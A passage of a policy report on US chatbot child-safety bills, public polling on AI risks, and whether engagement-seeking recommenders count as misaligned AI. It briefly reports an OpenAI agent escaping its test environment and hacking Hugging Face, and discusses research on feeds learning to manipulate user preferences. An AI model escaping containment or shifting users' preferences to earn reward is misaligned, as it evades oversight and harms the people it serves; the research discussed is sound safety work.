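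IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* summarises the witnesses' testimony as a call for compulsory safety testing and possibly age checks. Nobody asked for the fiduciary duty that Harris had proposed in 2019. The companies declined to attend, so senators heard the families' allegations without the defence that OpenAI later gave in court. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI had promised to detect underage users and let parents set "blackout hours".

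In 2026 two Senate committees moved from testimony to votes. On 30 April, with parents in the room, the Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the families' accounts with driving the vote. On 5 August the Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package covering both social media and chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn said that "the era of Big Tech profiting off of our children is over" (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Like Harris's earlier complaint, hers was about profit, but it covered only children.

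### The trade commission asks about money

Five days before the 2025 hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven chatbot providers to answer questions. The seven included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI, and had to explain how they build, test, monetise and safeguard their systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The Commission specifically asked how they make money from engagement.

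The Commission can compel such answers without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so it could learn things outside researchers can't, such as which measures a company consults before it releases a model. But an inquiry like this normally ends in a report and places no new duties on the companies. The Commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A chatbot company replaces its models several times in that period, so a report that took as long would mostly describe products that were no longer available.

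### California signs one bill and vetoes another

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter one. The two decisions show which parts of the campaigners' case could become law.

Under SB 243, a company must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they refer users to crisis services.

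An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. This provision closely resembled Harris's 2013 slot-machine argument, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

AB 1064 addressed engagement and flattery directly. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, or putting engagement ahead of the required safeguards. Newsom said restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools altogether.

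He had a point about the wording. A language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes it hard enough, so a company could rarely promise that its chatbot wasn't foreseeably capable of flattering a child. A rule limiting how often a chatbot flatters children in a standard test would have been easier to meet, but regulators would have had to agree on the test first. SB 243 avoids the problem because most of its duties concern visible features, such as a notice or a reminder. A company can comply with all of those duties and still train its model to bring people back every day.

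### The main bills and laws

Legislators in other states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026. The measures below show the range of what they and Congress considered.

| Measure | What it would do, or does | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Requires disclosure, a crisis procedure and break reminders for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
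| California AB 1064 | Bars companion chatbots for children unless they meet strict conditions | State penalties and private lawsuits | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Requires disclosure and a crisis procedure, and bans manipulative ways of prolonging a minor's attachment | State consumer-protection law | Signed in 2026, with effect from January 2027 |
| New York S 9051 | Bans companion chatbots for under-18s | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |
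| GUARD Act, US Senate | Bans AI companions for minors, and requires age checks and disclosure | Federal and state officials, up to $250,000 per violation, plus criminal penalties | Approved by committee in April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Makes AI systems products for the purposes of liability | Federal and state officials, and injured people | Introduced in September 2025 |

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to disclose every three hours that they are machines and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes the unanimous vote for S 9051, a much stricter measure that took the state from requiring reminders to banning the chatbots for children in about a year.

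Washington's law comes closest to the advocates' idea of an attachment economy. The manipulative techniques it lists include excessive praise meant to keep a child attached, and feigned loneliness or guilt when the child tries to leave. The evidence for this rule, from the experiments on companion apps by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, is firmer than for most of the others, though the participants were adults.

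Senator Dick Durbin and Hawley, who had argued for private lawsuits in 2023, introduced the AI LEAD Act, whose full name begins "Aligning Incentives." Judges have disagreed about whether such software is a product. The act would settle that question by statute and let people sue over careless design or missing warnings. Of the measures in the table, it depends least on guessing which features are harmful. A company would decide how to make its chatbot safer, knowing that it would have to pay for injuries. But that works only if families can prove that a chatbot caused the harm, which is the hardest part of their existing cases.

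The GUARD Act attracted 19 cosponsors from both parties. It would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May. A gentler bill, the CHATBOT Act from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would have companies offer "family accounts" that let parents set time limits and switch off notifications. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a third bill to address emotional dependence as well as harmful content (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

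The House chose lighter duties in the KIDS Act, which it passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The bill would require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, and it includes many provisions on social media and pornography. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that 44 state attorneys general feared the bill would weaken their power to enforce stronger rules, although its supporters describe it as a minimum that states can exceed.

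The House left out the duty of care, the main provision of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. The duty would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to prevent certain harms to minors. It is weaker than the fiduciary duty Harris wanted, under which a platform would struggle to justify a feed that teenagers regret using. Under a duty of care, a company could keep seeking engagement if it took sensible precautions against the listed harms.

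Even this weaker duty has stalled. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In autumn 2026 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the new version by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Members of both chambers call the duty of care a red line, and Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that they hadn't reached a compromise. Supporters hoped to pass a package after the midterm elections. The same packages now include chatbot provisions, so a dispute over Instagram can delay rules for ChatGPT that few members oppose.

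### Which remedies came from social media?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are reusing an approach that had already failed for social media. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She accepts that suicides and other recent cases show a need for rules, but she thinks age checks for all users, bans, time limits and talk of addiction don't suit chatbots, which differ so much from social media feeds.

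| Provision | Origin | What changes with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Laws on social media and pornography | They can also stand between an adult and a tool for work or private questions |
| Time limits and reminders | Break prompts on social media apps | A long conversation can itself make the safeguards less reliable |
| Duty of care | Kids Online Safety Act | The company's own model writes the words |
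| Parental controls | Phones and social media apps | Parents may be able to read what a child has confided |
| Disclosure that it is a machine | Mostly new | A user may know this and still feel attached |
| Crisis procedure | Mostly new | The software has to recognise a crisis and respond during the conversation |
| Limits on human-like manner | New | The rule is about how the chatbot talks |

Two of the newer provisions have precedents in social media. Since 2019 California has required automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote, a rule that legislators wrote with fake social media accounts in mind. Social networks also show helplines to people who search for posts about self-harm. But a chatbot, unlike a feed, replies to the person, and there may be no one else in the conversation to suggest calling for help.

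Ambrose's criticism holds up better for some remedies than for others. She advises against relying on warning labels, and the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues supports her. But its results cast at least as much doubt on the disclosure rule, which is new to chatbots and appears in nearly every bill, because simply stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The rule is popular partly because it costs companies almost nothing, though it may still help young children, or people whose chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist.

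She also tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but the trials of flattering chatbots are a reason to take it seriously, even though the participants were adults. A law against sycophancy would face other problems, since courts might treat it as a regulation of speech.

Time limits are also better justified for chatbots than Ambrose allows, because OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That supports limiting the length of a single conversation. The three-hour reminder in SB 243 is instead based on continuous use, and it comes very late, since a teenager could write hundreds of messages before seeing one.

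Some of Ambrose's proposals also come from social media policy. She favours parental controls and a "child flag", a setting on a phone or computer that tells apps the user is underage. Whether a remedy was borrowed from social media policy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work. Few of the families who testified would oppose her advice to deal specifically with conversations about suicide and to fund more research.

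A law's effect also depends on which products it covers. California's definition covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. After criticism, the sponsors of the GUARD Act narrowed its ban to AI companions, meaning systems that respond to emotional disclosures or present a lasting persona. Whether the narrower ban would cover a general assistant that becomes a confidant depends on how a court reads "emotional disclosures". It might not apply to the case of Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, even though his case moved many senators and helped inspire the ban.

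Companies have an interest in these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption can make sense, as for a bot that only tracks parcels. But if a law covers small companion apps and leaves out the assistants that more than a billion people use, it will miss most of the conversations in which someone mentions suicide.

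### The objection to age checks

A ban for minors works only if the company knows who is a minor. Legislators have taken three approaches to this problem. SB 243's extra protections apply when a company knows that a user is underage, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The House's KIDS Act would apply some chatbot rules when a company "knows or should have known". Mullin (2026) argues in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* that a cautious company will therefore check users' ages, even though the bill doesn't formally require it. The GUARD Act would order companies that offer AI companions to check.

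Civil-liberties groups object that nobody can identify children online without also checking adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Committee, points out that a bouncer looks at a card and hands it back, while an online service may keep a copy. Hackers have already broken into companies that verify ages. The day before the Judiciary Committee's vote, Fight for the Future (2026) called the GUARD Act "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The group warned that people censor themselves when the government can connect their questions to their names, and said that many now use chatbots as they once used search engines.

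A company can avoid asking everyone for documents by estimating age from how people write and what they ask. In a made-up example, a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and the estimate is right 95% of the time for both groups. The software flags 95,000 minors and misses 5,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, almost a third of everyone it flags. Those adults then have to prove their age or accept a version made for children. The company can flag fewer adults by flagging only people it is very sure are minors, but it will then miss more minors.

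The sponsors of the GUARD Act answered some of the criticism. They limited the age checks to AI companions and allowed more ways to verify age, including financial records and accounts for which a phone's operating system or an app store has already verified the user's age. With an app-store account, the chatbot company might learn only that the user is an adult. EFF acknowledged the improvement but pointed out that these methods still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. It also noted that the sponsors had raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, which could lead small developers to shut out young users altogether.

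Supporters think the danger justifies age checks. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, praised the vote as protection from "dangerously designed products" and urged the full Senate to act quickly. Supporters can also argue that companies already sort users by age without a federal order, as Character.AI has had to do since it ended open-ended chat for minors. The main open questions are therefore what data companies may collect when they check ages and how soon they must delete it.

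Ambrose's child flag would collect the least data, because a parent would set it once for each device and adults would not have to prove their age. But it protects only children whose parents set it, and OpenAI's parental controls have the same weakness. A House bill from Jake Auchincloss and Erin Houchin would have app stores send age signals to apps. A subcommittee approved it in December 2025, but the House left it out of the KIDS Act.

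Parental access raises a separate privacy problem. The CHATBOT Act, according to EFF's letter, would require companies to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of teenagers, along with tools to analyse it. Parents of teenagers could decline the family account, but companies would still have to build the system. EFF argues that a 17-year-old can borrow a library book without the government requiring a parent's permission, and should be just as free to ask an AI assistant about the same subject. The comparison works for a question about history, but less well for months of conversation with software that remembers what the teenager said and may encourage them to keep talking.

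EFF would prefer a privacy law for everyone that limits what companies may do with chat logs, including training on them. Such a law would protect adults, whom most of the bills largely leave out, and would not require age checks. Florida and Garcia both allege that companies want conversations as training data, so the law would also remove one commercial reason to prolong them. But it would not stop a companion app from telling a lonely user that it would be hurt if she logged off.

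## What do opinion surveys show about which AI dangers people fear?

In surveys, large majorities worry about AI's effects on children, but about as many want AI kept under human control, and fewer worry about romantic chatbots. Voters' fears therefore only partly match the focus of the chatbot bills, most of which deal with children and companion apps. The answers depend on whether a pollster asks people to rate each danger separately or to choose between them.

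### How worried are people overall?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the research site Our World in Data. He used only surveys that recruited people at random. Opt-in polls, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, only 3% did.

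| Survey, 2026 | Adults | What it asked about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% |
| Bentley-Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
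| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | Most, including 17% "extremely bad" | Fewer, including 2% "extremely good" |

The Gallup figure for harm comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that most people in the Ipsos survey called AI bad for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of people in its survey also said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

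All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but they differ widely on how many people welcome it. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac reported whether people chose more harm or more good, and a third chose good. Offering "Not sure" as an answer also affects the results. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that around a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions.

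People are also uneasy about the speed of development. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

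People elsewhere are often more hopeful. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful. Using AI evidently doesn't reassure everyone. In an earlier YouGov survey of Americans, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

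### Do children and relationships come before loss of control?

When people rate each danger separately, they are about as concerned about children as about control of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did distinguish between goals, since only about half gave technological innovation that priority, and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

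The best-matched figure on children comes from a poll of over 2,000 registered voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. MacKenzie reports in *Supermajority of respondents concerned about AI's impact on youth* that three in four were concerned about AI's effect on younger generations, and 63% were concerned about chatbots designed to form romantic relationships. Comparing the three in four with AP-NORC's eight in ten means little, because the advocacy group's poll asked about worry and AP-NORC's asked about priorities for government.

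Comparisons between two dangers are better when the same people rate both. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 79% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. However, YouGov asked about technology in general, which includes phones and social media. People can also fear losing control of AI without expecting extinction.

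Travis M.'s *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans recruited online rated their concern about 16 AI dangers from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Relationships with AI came fifteenth, ahead only of the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer. Many neighbouring items have overlapping margins of error, so the middle of the order is uncertain, but the results don't suggest that adults worry more about attachment to chatbots than about loss of control. Attachment may rank low partly because few adults have much experience of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in ten adults use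 chatbots for emotional support.

The study didn't include harm to children, which is the main reason legislators give for the chatbot bills. People who rated one concern highly also tended to rate the others highly. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in people's answers. Many people seem to have a general level of worry about AI that they apply to whatever danger a pollster mentions.

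A forced choice between dangers removes the effect of general worry about AI, but it can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 people worry about both dangers, 50 of them slightly more about misuse and the other 30 more about agents. Separate ratings would show 80% worried about each danger. A forced choice would show 50% for misuse and 30% for agents, which looks like a clear ranking even though most people fear both.

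The choice Quinnipiac offered respondents also leaves out the campaigners' main complaint, because a company whose chatbot makes a teenager dependent on it is neither using AI to attack humanity nor losing control of an agent. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample to choose between harm to children and loss of control.

Open-ended questions let people name dangers that a pollster might not have listed. In *Particip-AI* (2024), researchers asked members of the public to think of future uses for AI and describe what could go wrong. For misuse and unintended consequences, participants most often described social and psychological effects (35%), followed by economic ones (33%). For uses that performed badly, they most often described economic harm. This supports the campaigners' belief that people care about what technology does to their minds and relationships. However, participants chose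 the uses themselves, and someone thinking of an AI tutor will describe different dangers from someone thinking of a military drone.

### How many people fear extinction?

Pollsters have reported figures for fear of extinction from about a quarter of Americans to nearly three-quarters.

| What people were considering | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
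| The risk that AI could destroy humanity | A poll reported in September 2026 | About two-thirds saw a moderate risk |
| AI causing the end of humanity | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Whether AI will make humanity extinct | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% think it likely |
| Their top two political issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% listed AI |

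The second row comes from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the third from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The last two come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

Quinnipiac's wording is easy to agree with. Someone who thinks AI has a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" that it could "potentially" do so. Roser writes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that they expect AI to end humanity. When The Argument asked whether that outcome was likely, far fewer people agreed.

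A quarter of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Jain's title suggests that they don't care about extinction, which is one possible explanation. Voters may also name the problems they expect a politician to solve soon, such as prices. Or some may have called extinction likely without having thought much about it, since agreeing with a pollster is easy.

Limiting the number of answers lowers the figures for older dangers too. In YouGov's earlier survey, 70% called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war. The polls were taken at different times, but the three-answer limit probably explains some of the difference.

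### Polls that campaigners pay for

In February 2026, while Meta and Google were on trial in Los Angeles, the Tech Oversight Project commissioned an online poll of 1,000 voters. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026) first told them that the companies had buried research on harm and had "made targeting children as young as 4 key to their business model". It then asked whether Big Tech should be held accountable for what the trial had revealed. Voters were given only the plaintiffs' case, so their answers show how people react to it, not what they thought beforehand.

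Campaigners' polls can still be useful when the question is neutral, and when two polls differ in one important word. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, collected polls on whether states should be free to regulate AI. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but 81% agreed that Congress shouldn't stop states from enforcing their own laws to protect "kids' safety and privacy online". The questions differ in other ways, but the gap of about 20 points suggests why opponents of preemption (federal law overriding state law) emphasize children.

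*Proceed with Caution*, by the centre-left think tank Third Way, found that 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots used by children, the third most popular proposal in the poll. This is good evidence of broad support, but people can support such standards while worrying more about something else.

### Do people connect AI with social media?

Nobody seems to have asked Americans directly whether their experience of social media has shaped their view of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked what type of AI first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and only 2% social media. Harris and Raskin called social media feeds humanity's "first contact" with AI, but few people think of feeds first when they hear "AI". Using social media may still have taught people to distrust technology companies.

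YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adults between 18 February and 1 March how various technologies had affected their own lives. The results for AI and social media were similar.

| Effect on own life | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat positive | 30% | 35% |
| Neither | 35% | 32% |
| Very or somewhat negative | 26% | 30% |

Similar totals don't show that the same people gave the same answers. YouGov could check whether those who say social media harmed them are also warier of AI. Even a strong correlation might only mean that some people dislike new technology in general, so a pollster would also need to ask people why they answered as they did.

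Distrust of companies is the most promising link between people's experience of social media and their fears about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Third Way's poll, only 7% thought technology companies could be trusted to set their own child safety policies. The campaigners would expect these results if people had learned from social media. However, neither poll shows where the distrust came from, and AI companies have also given people reasons to distrust them.

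In Travis M.'s study, half the participants read longer descriptions of each danger. The longer description of ceding control to AI used the recommendations on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram as an example, and said algorithms had left people "glued to their phones". Across all 16 dangers, average concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study didn't isolate the effect of the social media example.

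### Did opinion move after the campaigns?

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked much the same question since 2021, which makes its results the best guide to change over time.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
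| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months Harris and Raskin released *The AI Dilemma*, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Senate held its first hearing on AI oversight. Even if each of the talk's 3.6 million views came from a different American adult, it would have reached only about 1.4% of American adults, so it can't have produced a 14-point rise directly, though it may have contributed through news coverage.

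The figures then stayed almost flat while Megan Garcia and the Raines sued, parents testified in the Senate, and *The AI Doc* reached cinemas. These events may still have affected opinion. Pew's question doesn't measure strength of feeling, so a person who went from mildly worried to alarmed would give the same answer. Good experiences with AI may also have offset bad news.

Other surveys did find a recent rise in the share of Americans who see AI as harmful. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Quinnipiac figures reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Gallup (2026) notes that this change followed two years of improving attitudes and was especially large among young adults.

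The Raines' lawsuit and the Senate hearing with bereaved parents fall within that year, but so do many other events, and the timing alone doesn't show that the campaign caused the trend. Worry about jobs is an obvious alternative explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac finished its March interviews two days before the verdict in Kaley's case and four days before *The AI Doc* opened. Its September figure was 53%, so this measure didn't rise after either event.

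Political party explains some of the change in opinion. In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A message that persuaded everyone equally would not produce this pattern. Liberals may have become warier partly because President Trump opposed slowing AI down, but these polls can't test that explanation.

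### Does reading about extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim in three randomised online experiments with 10,800 people.

Three survey experiments in 2024 included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third study included all of these ratings. Reading about existential risk had small effects compared with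 reading nothing.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the false alarms that come from testing many hypotheses at once. After the correction, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained statistically significant. The headlines therefore made existential harm seem more possible, without consistently reducing concern about present harm. The drop of 0.42, the best evidence for the critics, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it.

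People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not children's attachment to chatbots. They also measured opinion right after people on an opt-in research site had read for a few minutes, and months of news coverage could have a different effect. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that the result doesn't settle how talk of extinction affects institutions, including which research gets funding and what regulators work on.

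The experiment tests distraction in only one direction. For the humane-technology advocates, the more important question is the reverse, whether hearing about present harms makes people worry less about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't analyse this, but their data are public and could help answer it, because one group read only about immediate harms.

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious come closest to testing the reverse. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people continuously recorded their reactions as they listened to a message. The rounds took place in July and August, with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women. The script began with present problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks.

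In the first round, the script supported those risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering. Learning about a recent event apparently changed their minds, which the longer descriptions in Travis M.'s study had failed to do for its participants.

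Starting with harm to children didn't stop these people from taking loss of control seriously. But everyone heard about present harms first, so the groups can't show what effect hearing about them had. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign half of the participants to hear only the Hugging Face story and the rest to hear the story of a child harmed by a chatbot before it.

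## Is a chatbot that seeks engagement a misaligned AI?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, treats social media feeds as an early, small case of uncontrollable AI, a danger that pollsters usually list separately from addictive products. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he discusses algorithms that companies designed to maximise clicks. Russell says such an algorithm can get more clicks if it acts to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only shows users what they already like. He thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the results and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

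Russell's argument combines the incentive and misalignment framings. The company chose clicks as the target because clicks earn money, and the algorithm learned to get them in a way nobody had intended. If Russell is right, critics of social media and AI safety researchers have been describing the same failure.

### Did feeds learn to change people?

Russell's conclusion follows only if the algorithm optimizes for clicks, predictable people click more, posts can change what people want, and training can produce an algorithm that changes people to get more clicks. The first condition is roughly true of older feeds and needs only small changes to fit newer ones, which also predict replies and viewing time.

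The claim about predictability is partly right. Suppose a feed has one slot each evening, and a woman clicks only if the post suits her mood. If she is equally likely to want sport, music, cooking or politics, the best possible algorithm gets a click on one evening in four. If she comes to want politics on seven evenings out of ten, it can show her politics every time and get a click on those seven. But she would be just as predictable if she never clicked on anything. The algorithm gains from users who click reliably, and a devoted football fan is as easy to serve as a political extremist.

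The last premise is the most doubtful, because it depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a click and doesn't change the user's tastes, so each of the next 20 posts also has a 10% chance. Post B has only an 8% chance, but changes her tastes so that each of the next 20 has an 11% chance.

clicks after A = 0.10 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.10

clicks after B = 0.08 + 20 × 0.11 = 2.28

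A program that counts only the next click picks A, while one that also counts later clicks picks B and has in effect learned to change her. The formula that X published is closer to the first program, because it scores each post by the reactions that post is likely to get. Facebook has at least experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications, a method that can count later rewards. A company can also select for later clicks without reinforcement learning, by testing several versions of a feed for a month and keeping the one with the most clicks.

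There is little direct evidence that feeds did what Russell describes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, studied systems with an incentive to shift users' tastes. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported that certain systems "try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state". But the researchers ran their experiments on simulated users, so the results show what such an algorithm would learn if people's tastes changed as the simulation assumed. They also proposed estimating, before release, how a system would shift people's preferences, and favouring systems that keep those preferences close to how they would have developed anyway.

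A simpler explanation also fits most of what people have seen on real feeds. Angry political posts get clicks today, so an algorithm would promote them even if they never changed anyone's mind. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed wrongly counted outrage as interest, whereas the algorithm in Russell's argument models its users well enough to change them. Even proof that a feed had changed people's politics wouldn't confirm his explanation, since the feed could have done so without being rewarded for the change. Russell's argument therefore explains well what a far-sighted algorithm would have an incentive to do, but the evidence that real feeds did it is weak.

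### Misaligned with whom?

By 2020 the example was also well established outside the research field. Quanta Magazine (2020) called YouTube's recommendations the "most alarming" case of misaligned AI. One objection is that YouTube wanted viewing time and the system delivered it. It's odd to call a machine misaligned when it does what its owner wants, even if it causes harm.

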